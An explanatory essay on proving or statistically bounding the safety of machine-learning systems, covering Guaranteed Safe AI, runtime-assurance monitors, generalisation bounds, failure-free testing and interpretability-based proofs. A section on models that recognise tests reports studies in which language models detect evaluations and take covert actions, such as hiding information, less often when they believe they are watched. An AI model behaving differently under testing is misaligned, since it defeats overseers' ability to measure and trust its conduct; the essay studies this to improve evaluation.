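Suppose a car's speedometer reads 20 metres per second. In the world model, the speedometer is accurate to within 0.5 metres per second, and the brakes engage within 0.2 seconds and then slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second. The specification is that the car never hits a stationary object. At worst, the car covers 20.5 × 0.2 = 4.1 metres before the brakes engage and 20.5² / (2 × 5) = 42.0 metres afterwards. The verifier can therefore prove that the car will stop in time if it applies the brakes 47 metres from an object.

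This world model gives a limit that the brakes' grip should stay within, not a prediction of the grip itself. Researchers call this a sound over-approximation. The guarantee can also be weaker than a proof for every case. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computing time.

They argue that testing alone cannot support high confidence in a dangerous system, because testers may miss what an attacker later finds. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, they write, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since cut failures to below 0.4% per decade. That comparison supports using models more than it supports proof, since bridge engineers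 combine their models with generous safety margins and inspections.

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that no world model is accurate enough for open settings such as a street or a conversation. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, quotes his view that any proofs will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software contained no design errors, but not that the craft would land safely on Mars.

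The same objection applies to the proof about the car. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second. It would then need about 109 metres to stop and would hit the object, even though the proof would still be valid.

Defenders reply that the guarantee holds given stated assumptions. As *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains, a model has to be accurate but need not be exact, so an engineer who is unsure about the road can widen the model's range of road conditions to include ice. Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and this one at least makes them explicit. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British programme, added in reply to Dickson that the specification may itself contain probabilities, so the approach does not require a zero failure rate.

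Whether this reply succeeds depends on how much the system can still do once the model allows for enough possibilities to be true. A car that allows for ice everywhere has to brake for anything within 109 metres, which would make it useless in a town. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be both sound and informative. That seems too sweeping, since engineers can set good limits on how brakes and power lines behave. But it is hard to see what the limits would be for the effect of a chatbot's advice on a reader's life.

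The defenders cite a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that could beat most people. Its developers trained it in a simulation that represented the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs. This crude model was good enough to train a robot that played well, but the example doesn't settle whether a proof about the model would hold for the real robot, because nobody had proved a limit on the model's error.

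Assumptions are also easier to improve once somebody has written them down. In a NASA report, *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) sort them into assumptions about the operating environment, the platform (including sensor noise and broken parts), the training data and the algorithm. They warn that violating one could invalidate all the verification. An engineer can test the braking assumption on wet roads with worn tyres. She can also fit a sensor that estimates grip and use its reading instead of a fixed limit. She then has to assume only that the sensor works, not that every road is dry, and she can test the sensor thoroughly.

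Dickson's objection therefore defeats any claim to have proved unconditionally that a system is safe in the real world. Some advocates have invited the objection by claiming too much. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who says he likes formal verification, writes in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many papers "substantially over-claim". The objection doesn't defeat a conditional guarantee, which can be well worth having if there is good evidence that its conditions hold.

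### The research programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the proposal since 2024 through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. According to Ammann, the original plan was to show AI systems doing useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. These demonstrations were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

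The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped a plan to fund a team dedicated to developing specialised AI because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from that plan to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

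ARIA then cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as programme director, and eight new projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. In a call for proposals, ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", which is close to what defenders of conditional guarantees would want.

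Dickson might see this as a concession, because a program's surroundings are mostly other programs, which have exact descriptions. ARIA's own reasons are that powerful models became openly available sooner than it expected and that AI-assisted cyberattacks made secure software urgent. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications, and the physical projects from the first round are running to completion. One of those teams has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains. But the programme ends in 2027, and with its new focus it will probably not settle whether world models can support useful proofs in open settings.

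### Runtime assurance

Engineers can also get a guarantee about a system that contains a network by designing the system so that its safety does not depend on the network. In runtime assurance, the network controls the system most of the time, while a conventional program called the monitor checks the network's behavior. If the monitor detects danger, it switches control to a simple fallback controller. Engineers write the monitor and the fallback by hand, with full specifications, and prove them correct.

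In the car, the fallback controller brakes as hard as it can. Ten times a second, the monitor checks whether the fallback could still stop the car in time if the network drove as badly as possible for another tenth of a second. Suppose the car can gain at most 3 metres per second of speed each second. At a measured 20 metres per second, its true speed could reach 20.8 metres per second by the next check, and it could travel 2.1 metres before then. Stopping from that speed takes up to 47.4 metres, so the monitor leaves the network in control only if the nearest object is more than 49.5 metres away.

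The proof's invariant is that the fallback can still stop the car in time. This is true when the car sets off. At each check, either the monitor confirms that it will stay true until the next check, or the fallback takes over and stops the car. So the car never hits a stationary object, whatever the network does, provided the world model is right and the monitor has the correct distance. The proof is a few lines long and doesn't depend on the network's size or weights.

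*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends a version of this called the black-box simplex architecture. The verifier only has to show that the fallback can recover from whatever the network does over the next few time steps, which is far easier than proving that the network will always behave safely.

Whether someone has proved "the system" safe depends on what they count as part of it. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, similarly notes that researchers may count a filter attached to a language model as part of the system or as an external control on it.

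Runtime assurance works only for dangers that a monitor can measure. A monitor can check that a car stays at least 10 metres behind the vehicle in front, or that aircraft keep 1,000 feet apart vertically and 5 nautical miles horizontally. Van Wesel and Goodloe, who give these examples, contrast them with rules such as "do not behave erratically", which are hard to state formally and which the learned component itself would have to satisfy. Harmful chatbot answers are similarly hard to define formally. Refusing to reply would be an easy fallback, but the monitor has no formula for deciding when to use it.

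The system also needs a safe state it can reach. A car can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its fallback has to be a controller that can keep it flying. Even in a car, sudden braking may cause a collision from behind. There is also no point in using the network if the monitor intervenes every few minutes.

A monitor can also check the world model by comparing what happens with what the model allows. This is useful when a guarantee is conditional, because the monitor checks the conditions. The commenter who called useful over-approximations risible likes the idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The monitor may, however, detect a failed condition too late. A car that detects ice only when it brakes no longer has enough room to stop, so the monitor has to estimate grip beforehand and make the car keep a longer distance when grip is poor.

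The car's safety in the example also depends on the distance reading. If a learned detector supplies it, the car is only as safe as the detector, and the proof about the monitor adds little. Radar can measure distance without a learned detector, but it sometimes misses objects. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the standard engineering response, which is to use two different sensors. If each misses one object in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. The independence assumption is weak because heavy rain can blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

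## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

An engineer who says that a sensor misses one object in 1,000 has usually counted misses in a sample. A theorem can turn such a count into a guarantee, though a weaker one than a robustness proof gives, because the guarantee allows some failures and has a stated chance of being wrong. The theorems are undisputed, but it is uncertain whether the system will meet inputs like those in the sample.

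### Proving the training code correct

People can prove outright that a training program does what its designers intended. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, describe Certigrad, a training program that they wrote and proved correct in the proof assistant Lean. Training moves the weights according to the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. Certigrad trains models that make random choices, so it estimates the gradient from random samples. The main theorem is that this estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over the random choices equals the true gradient. If one entry of the true gradient is 4, the program may return 3 half the time and 5 half the time, but it may not return 3 and 6 equally often, because the average would be 4.5.

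Trying to prove such a theorem exposes mistakes in the code. In one example, a developer needs the slope of ln(1 + eˣ) and writes 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean reduces the correctness claim to 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is false for every x except 0. The right-hand side is the correct formula. Without the proof attempt, she would have noticed only that training went badly, which can have many other causes.

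Certigrad's proof assumes exact real numbers, while the running program uses floating-point numbers and an unverified library, Eigen, for matrix operations. More importantly, the theorem covers only the calculation of each gradient, and correct training code can still produce a poor network. Selsam and colleagues had to run Certigrad to find out how well it trained. When they trained a model of handwritten digits, the loss fell as fast as with Google's TensorFlow, but each pass through the data took 7% longer.

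### How many examples a guarantee needs

A guarantee about accuracy on new data needs a theorem about sampling. Suppose an engineer has a finished network and draws n new examples, independently, from the same source as the inputs it will meet in use. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the error rate on her sample differs from the true error rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To keep that chance below δ, she needs

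n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) requires about 18,400 test examples. This number does not depend on the size of the network, so a model with a trillion weights needs no more examples than a tiny one.

The formula fails for the training examples, because training selects the network for doing well on them. One person who tosses a coin ten times is unlikely to get ten heads, but if 1,000 people do it, the chance that at least one of them gets ten heads is 62%. In the same way, among a huge number of possible networks, some will fit the training examples by luck.

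The simplest generalisation bound deals with this by adding up the chance of a misleading result over every network that training could have produced. If H is the set of those networks and |H| is their number, the requirement becomes

n ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

The guarantee then holds for all the networks at once, so it doesn't matter how the training program picks one. But it takes a very large number of examples. A network the size of those in ACAS Xu has about 13,000 weights, and if each takes 32 bits, there are 2^416,000 possible networks. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 58 million examples, while 738 held-out examples would give the same margin for a network fixed in advance.

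The formula is also useful when people reuse a test set. If an engineer compares 100 finished models on the same held-out examples and keeps the best, then |H| is 100, and a one-point margin requires about 41,500 examples instead of 18,400.

Researchers call a bound vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than guessing. The simple bound is nearly always vacuous for large networks, so they use a different version. Before seeing the data, they divide the permitted chance of error δ among the networks, giving larger shares to those with shorter descriptions. The formula then uses roughly the length of the chosen network's compressed description instead of the length of all its weights. If training produced a network that compresses to 1,000 bits, about 142,000 examples would be enough instead of 58 million. Intuitively, this is because a network with such a short description cannot memorise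 142,000 unrelated labels.

### The tightest bounds for large models

The tightest bound for a large language model seems to be that of Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They further trained Qwen3.5-4B, an existing model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks whose answers a program can check: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Since the starting model is fixed, the bound only has to count the information needed to describe what the further training changed.

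To keep that change very small, they first trained a "teacher" version in the ordinary way, then trained a "student" to imitate it by adjusting only a few numbers per layer, each rounded to one of five values. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. With 95% confidence, its accuracy on new problems is at least its measured accuracy minus a margin of 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject. This guaranteed minimum exceeded the starting model's accuracy in every subject, by 9 to 51 points. In three of the subjects, with 440,000 to 500,000 examples, the length of the change's description accounted for 7 to 8 points of the margin, which by the formula corresponds to a change of roughly a kilobyte.

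The theorem also requires the starting model to be independent of the sampled problems. This is hard to confirm for Qwen3.5 because its training data are not public and some of the problems come from widely used collections.

Bounds are much looser for a whole language model than for a small change to one. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) bounds how often Meta's LLaMA2 models fail to rank the correct next token first. The bound is 47.50% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 58.26% for the 70-billion-parameter model, while random guessing would be wrong 99.99% of the time. These figures apply to versions of the models compressed to 2 bits per weight. They cover newly drawn next tokens only for contexts that appear in the evaluated text, so they don't bound the error on new documents.

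Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, reached the opposite conclusion about size, that bounds improve as models grow. The two results are compatible, because Finzi and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to the model, while Lotfi and colleagues evaluated all their LLaMA2 models on the same 1.2 trillion tokens. In a typical case from the 2025 paper, the measured loss is about 2, which corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing between 7 equally likely tokens, and the bound is about 3.8, which corresponds to 45. Random guessing would correspond to 50,000. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a weaker bound for Google's Gemma-2B of 13.60 bits, equivalent to about 12,400 equally likely tokens, when the measured loss corresponds to 86.

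*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that a bound for a compressed model need not hold for the original. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) address this by training a simple surrogate that has a good bound of its own, then counting how often it disagrees with the original on new, unlabelled inputs. Whenever the original is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. So if the surrogate errs on at most 8% of inputs and the two disagree on at most 3%, the original errs on at most 11%. Unlabelled inputs are also much easier to collect than labelled ones.

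Testing a finished model on held-out labelled data is a simpler way to measure its accuracy than a generalisation bound, and gives a tighter answer. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for a model chosen before the test problems are drawn, which removes the penalty for the model's description. With 4,096 new problems and 64 answers to each, the margin would be about 2.4 points. Generalisation bounds are more useful for explaining why learning works at all than for approving a product.

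### Failure-free testing and very rare failures

A margin of one percentage point is too wide for a failure that must happen less than once in a million uses. For rare failures, engineers usually run many tests and hope to see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. By this "rule of three", n tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The earlier figure of 0.3% for 1,000 altered photographs came from this rule. One failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

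Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running continuously would need 34 years, and strictly the count restarts whenever the software changes.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability such software needs. They also argued that having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote does not solve the problem. If the versions failed independently, each would need only a modest, testable failure rate. But experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the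 same inputs, and measuring how often they fail together takes as long as testing the whole system.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar result in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a person should believe after a run of successful tests. Someone who starts with no information about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure should assign a probability of t/(t + s) to another s hours without one. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 is therefore only 50%. Believing that a system will run for a billion hours without failing requires either about a billion hours of testing or strong evidence of another kind. For ordinary software, that evidence can include a specification and a proof. A pedestrian detector has neither, so its developers depend more heavily on tests.

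Many systems don't need aviation's standard. In the United States, about 1.09 people die per 100 million miles driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour.

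Driverless taxis have since made part of this feasible. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, an inflated airbag or a suspected serious injury. They had 96% fewer injury crashes in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%.

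This is strong evidence, and it didn't require a specification of good driving. But the researchers chose those outcomes partly because they are common enough for statistics at that mileage, and deaths are too rare. Even with no deaths, 56.7 million miles would only put an upper bound of 5.3 per 100 million miles on the death rate, almost five times the human rate. Waymo's published total had reached 127 million miles by September 2025, which would lower the bound to 2.4 if there were still no deaths. The company also updates its software, so the miles were driven by slightly different versions. Counting them together seems reasonable if each update is small and tested, but that is an engineering judgement, not a statistical one.

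### Conformal prediction and randomised smoothing

A guarantee can also cover individual answers. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, makes a classifier return a set of labels instead of one. The engineer keeps n labelled examples out of training and gives each a score for how badly the classifier's output fits the true label, such as 1 minus the probability it gave that label. She sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as a threshold. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, that is the 90th score. For a new input, the classifier returns every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

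The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α. This is because, if the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions, so it falls in the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds for any classifier, but a bad one returns large sets. For example, a pedestrian detector could answer "yes or no" every time, which is always correct but doesn't tell the user whether a pedestrian is there.

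The probability is also an average over all inputs. Suppose a tenth of the photographs are taken at night. A detector still meets the 90% guarantee if its sets contain the right answer for 95% of daytime photographs but only 50% of night-time ones. An engineer who needs the guarantee to hold for night driving has to calibrate separately on night-time examples.

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee of local robustness for networks too large for the deterministic proofs described earlier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set it out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They replace a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often when random noise changes every pixel. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and f gives the top label with probability at least p, where p is above ½. Then g returns the same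 label for every image within a distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

This formula is an exact theorem. The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can calculate p for a large network, so a program estimates a lower limit for it from samples. If f gives the same label on all of 100,000 noisy copies, then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence. The procedure therefore certifies a false radius for a given image with probability at most 0.1%.

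On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. That is an achievement for a network of that size, but the radius is small. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a typical image alters each by a third of one brightness step out of 255.

Unlike the other guarantees in this section, a smoothing certificate for one image does not depend on where the image came from, because the engineer generates the noise and so knows its distribution exactly. Only the 49% figure depends on the test images being typical.

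### When future inputs differ from the sample

Every other guarantee here assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the sample. Statisticians usually state this as the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) write the error rate as the total probability of the inputs on which the network is wrong, using an "operational profile" that states how likely each input is in use. The error rate can therefore change when the profile does, even if the network stays the same.

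Suppose a detector errs on 0.1% of daytime images and 5% of night-time ones. On a test sample with 2% night-time images, its error rate is about 0.2%. In a northern winter, when 40% of the images are taken at night, the rate rises to about 2.1%, ten times as high, even though the detector's weights haven't changed. The original guarantee still holds for the original mix of images.

A theorem also covers this situation. When the profile changes, the error rate can rise by at most the share of probability that has moved from some inputs to others. In the example that share is 38%, so the theorem only limits the error rate to 38%, which is too high to be useful. The problem is worse for very rare failures. If an engineer has shown a failure rate of one in a billion, new kinds of input that make up only one in a million inputs can raise it a thousandfold.

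Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for a task as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in use. He concludes that developers must combine measurement with other evidence about what makes the model fail. Bensalem and colleagues recognise the same uncertainty but still favour statistical guarantees, because they think existing verification methods cannot deliver proofs for such systems. The two positions are fairly close, because an approximate failure rate is very informative when the requirement is one error in 100 but nearly useless when it is one in a billion.

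*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes using generalisation bounds directly to calculate how often a system causes a hazard. If the result is too high, the developers add training data, especially unusual cases, and recalculate. Kaindl and Kramer note that this can break the bound's assumption that the training data resemble what the system meets in use. A training set in which a tenth of the scenes are near-collisions may produce a safer car, but it no longer resembles ordinary driving. The remedy is to keep a separate test set that matches ordinary driving. Even then, a margin of several percentage points is far too wide for a hazard that may occur only once in ten million hours.

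The best response to a known change in conditions is to collect a new sample. If a company moves its taxis to a snowy city, it can label a few thousand scenes from there and compute a new bound for the same network. It can also keep measuring the network's performance after release to detect changes that nobody foresaw, but neither method helps the first people who encounter the new conditions.

These guarantees assume that inputs are drawn at random, and attackers deliberately violate that assumption. A filter that wrongly passes one harmful request in 1,000 has a low failure rate on randomly drawn requests. But someone who can try 1,000 variations, each with that chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through, and someone who learns from each refusal will do better. Defending against an attacker requires knowing whether a failure exists and how hard it is to find, and an average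 failure rate shows neither. Randomised smoothing does cover attacks, but only those that keep the change to the input within a small radius.

### Models that recognise a test

A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More tests of the same kind would have made regulators more confident in an emissions figure that did not apply on the road.

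Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour on purpose, but a language model can acquire something similar in training. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 92%, and guessing would give 50%.

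*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that recognising a test can change what a model does. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen that belief, and more common when they weakened it. They could not rule out that the belief accounted for part of the improvement.

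When a model can recognise tests, the effective sample for the rule of three shrinks. Suppose a model passes all 10,000 tests but recognises 90% of them as tests. Only the other 1,000 are evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3% rather than 0.03%. Even that is optimistic, because the tests it didn't recognise may be the simpler ones. Nobody knows which 1,000 to count, either, because a model's output need not show that it has recognised a test. Running more tests doesn't solve these problems. Developers can make tests harder to tell from real use, for instance by basing them on recorded conversations, and they can check samples of the model's real work.

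### Whether the assumption is circular

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, make a more philosophical objection. They argue that the i.i.d. assumption makes guarantees circular when the thing to be learned is a true probability, such as the probability of rain tomorrow:

1. A learning guarantee limits how often the machine's answer is wrong.
2. If the target is the true probability, the answer is wrong whenever the forecast differs from that probability.
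3. Observation can't reveal this, because a rainy day is compatible with a true probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9.
4. The i.i.d. assumption fills the gap by supposing that all the observed days had the same true probability.
5. But that is already a claim about the true probability, which is what the machine was supposed to learn.

The argument doesn't apply to a pedestrian detector's error rate, since people can look at a scene and see whether the detector was wrong. Kim and Kang accept that the derivations are valid and that the theory is very useful in practice.

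Even for probabilities, "circular" seems too strong. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 18,400 times, gets heads 30% of the time, and assumes only that each toss is independent and has the same chance of heads. She can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is between 29% and 31%. She got that range from the tosses, because the assumption alone is compatible with any chance from 0 to 100%.

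Kim and Kang are right that no finite record can prove the assumption. This is the problem of induction, and it affects every prediction from experience, including the prediction that a car's brakes will grip tomorrow as they did today. The guarantee is therefore conditional, like the earlier proof about the braking car. It is still informative because people can look for evidence against its condition, for example by comparing this month's images with last year's or checking whether the error rate has drifted.

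Kim and Kang's own example of learning without the assumption shows how much it is needed. From a complete record of every sentence people have used up to some date, a machine can calculate exactly how frequent any given sentence is. Kim and Kang acknowledge that this result does not cover a sentence that has never occurred. An engineer who wants to know how a system will handle next year's inputs has no such record of them, and has to assume something about how next year will resemble the past.

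## Using an explanation of the network to prove or estimate its behaviour

Bound propagation and sampling bounds both work without any knowledge of how a network arrives at its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from the trained weights which algorithm a network carries out. If they succeed, a proof about the network could become much shorter, because one calculation about the algorithm can cover many inputs at once.

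### Proofs that use the mechanism

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a completely specified task, naming the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs. A computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by trying all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, but this takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the list would multiply the number of inputs by 64.

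The researchers then worked out that the networks' attention head divides its attention among the four numbers, giving a number about 3.44 times as much as a number one smaller. The head then copies the numbers into the output scores in proportion to the attention they get.

Suppose a network did exactly this, and the largest number, 10, appears once. In the worst case, the other three numbers are all 9. Each 9 gets 1/3.44 = 0.29 times as much attention as the 10, so the 10 receives 1/(1 + 3 × 0.29) = 53% of the total, the 9s together receive 47%, and the network answers 10. The same calculation works for any other largest number, and a repeated largest number gets an even bigger share. This proves the idealised network correct on all 16.8 million inputs.

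The trained networks match this description only roughly. Their scores also depend slightly on the order of the numbers, and the copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7. A proof has to allow for every such deviation, so it must use the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use the explanation to different degrees. The table shows four of them.

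| Proof strategy | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Try only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also handle the smaller numbers in groups | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy uses a property of networks with this structure. To show that a network is right on 10, 3, 7, 9, it is enough to check inputs that keep the 10 and the final 9 and contain at most one other number from the list, such as 10, 3, 3, 9 and 10, 7, 7, 9. This cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points.

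Even shorter proofs give much weaker guarantees because, like interval bounds, they find the worst case of each part of the network separately. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on a number y. When y is 1, the parts are 5 and −5, and when y is 2, they are −5 and 5, so the sum is always 0. A proof that finds each part's minimum separately gives a lower bound of −10. Someone who knows that the second part varies mainly with y can move that variation into the first part before taking the minimum, which gives the correct answer of 0. In the proofs of Gross and colleagues, this step accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2%.

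They also found that, among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be tighter for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses compact proofs to grade explanations by accuracy and simplicity. This seems useful even when nobody needs the proof, because an explanation that sounds right but omits something important will give a poor bound.

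### Small errors that a proof cannot ignore

Gross and colleagues could not shorten the proofs further because small errors accumulated. A network's attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, and a very simple matrix approximates their product well. Approximating each matrix separately takes less computation, but the proof must then assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound on accuracy useless. The errors don't build up like this in the real network, but the researchers had no short argument to show this, and they suspect that often none exists.

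Later work has improved the explanations without removing this obstacle. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a 2025 follow-up studied networks that had learned group operations, which are rules for combining things such as rotations. A more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound with a proof of the same length. But people still had to write each proof by hand, for one model and one task.

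The 2026 paper describes how a crosscoder could automate this. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe what happens in many layers of a model as a combination of a few "features". The proof limits the error in this description layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the error from the previous layer by at most a known factor, and the description of each layer adds an error of its own. If the factor is 3 and each layer adds at most 0.1, the total error is at most 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two, 1.3 after three and 4.0 after four.

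For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave informative bounds for individual layers but none for the whole model. Some of the error arises because several features act on the same node. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a node supplies only 30% of the total on average. Training the crosscoder to avoid this overlap raised that share to 80% but made its descriptions about 20% less accurate. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reasonably presents this as progress towards usable proofs, but reducing overlap doesn't change how errors grow from layer to layer.

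### Estimates that presume independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that typical-case estimates might replace worst-case limits, and point to a proposal by Christiano, Neyman and Xu in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that studies how to keep AI systems from acting against their developers' intentions. Their proposal concerns heuristic arguments, which work like proofs except at one kind of step. At that step, someone who has estimated the probabilities of A and B, and knows of no connection between them, multiplies the two to estimate the probability that both are true. If she later finds a connection, she revises the result.

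Their main example is twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone wants to know how many such pairs there are below a million. There are 78,498 primes in that range, so a number x picked at random is prime with probability 7.85%, and so, very nearly, is x + 2. If the two events were independent, both would happen with probability 0.0785² = 0.616%, which gives about 6,160 pairs. But there are connections:

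- If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too and twice as likely to be prime. The estimate rises to 12,320.
- If the events were independent, x and x + 2 would both avoid multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In fact this happens for only one x in three. Multiplying by 3/4 gives 9,240.
- The same reasoning for 5, 7 and all larger primes brings the estimate down to about 8,140.

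There are 8,169 pairs of twin primes below a million, so this argument's estimate is right to within half a percent. The argument also predicts that there are infinitely many twin primes, which nobody has proved.

Christiano and colleagues accept that a valid argument can make an estimate worse. In this example, the point about odd numbers is valid, but it increased the error from about 2,000 to over 4,000. An estimate therefore depends on which arguments people have found or chosen to mention. The only primes that differ by 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Yet the starting estimate for pairs x and x + 1 is again 6,160, and the same reasoning gives probability 1 that there are infinitely many.

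Unlike a heuristic argument, a proof excludes every connection that could change the answer. A proof checker returns "unknown" until it receives a valid proof, while a heuristic estimator always gives a best guess, with no guaranteed margin of error. No one has fully defined such an estimator. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have. For example, its estimates for two quantities should add up to its estimate for their sum, and irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

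*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates another difference between sampling and heuristic estimation. Suppose the known facts about a network's structure suggest that its average output is 0, but it returns 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is close to 1. A heuristic estimate would count those 100 inputs as 1 and all the others as 0, because nobody has given a reason why the others should be similar. Most people would rightly trust the sample here. ARC answers that if the network really does always return 1, there is a short explanation for it, and the estimator needs that explanation as an input.

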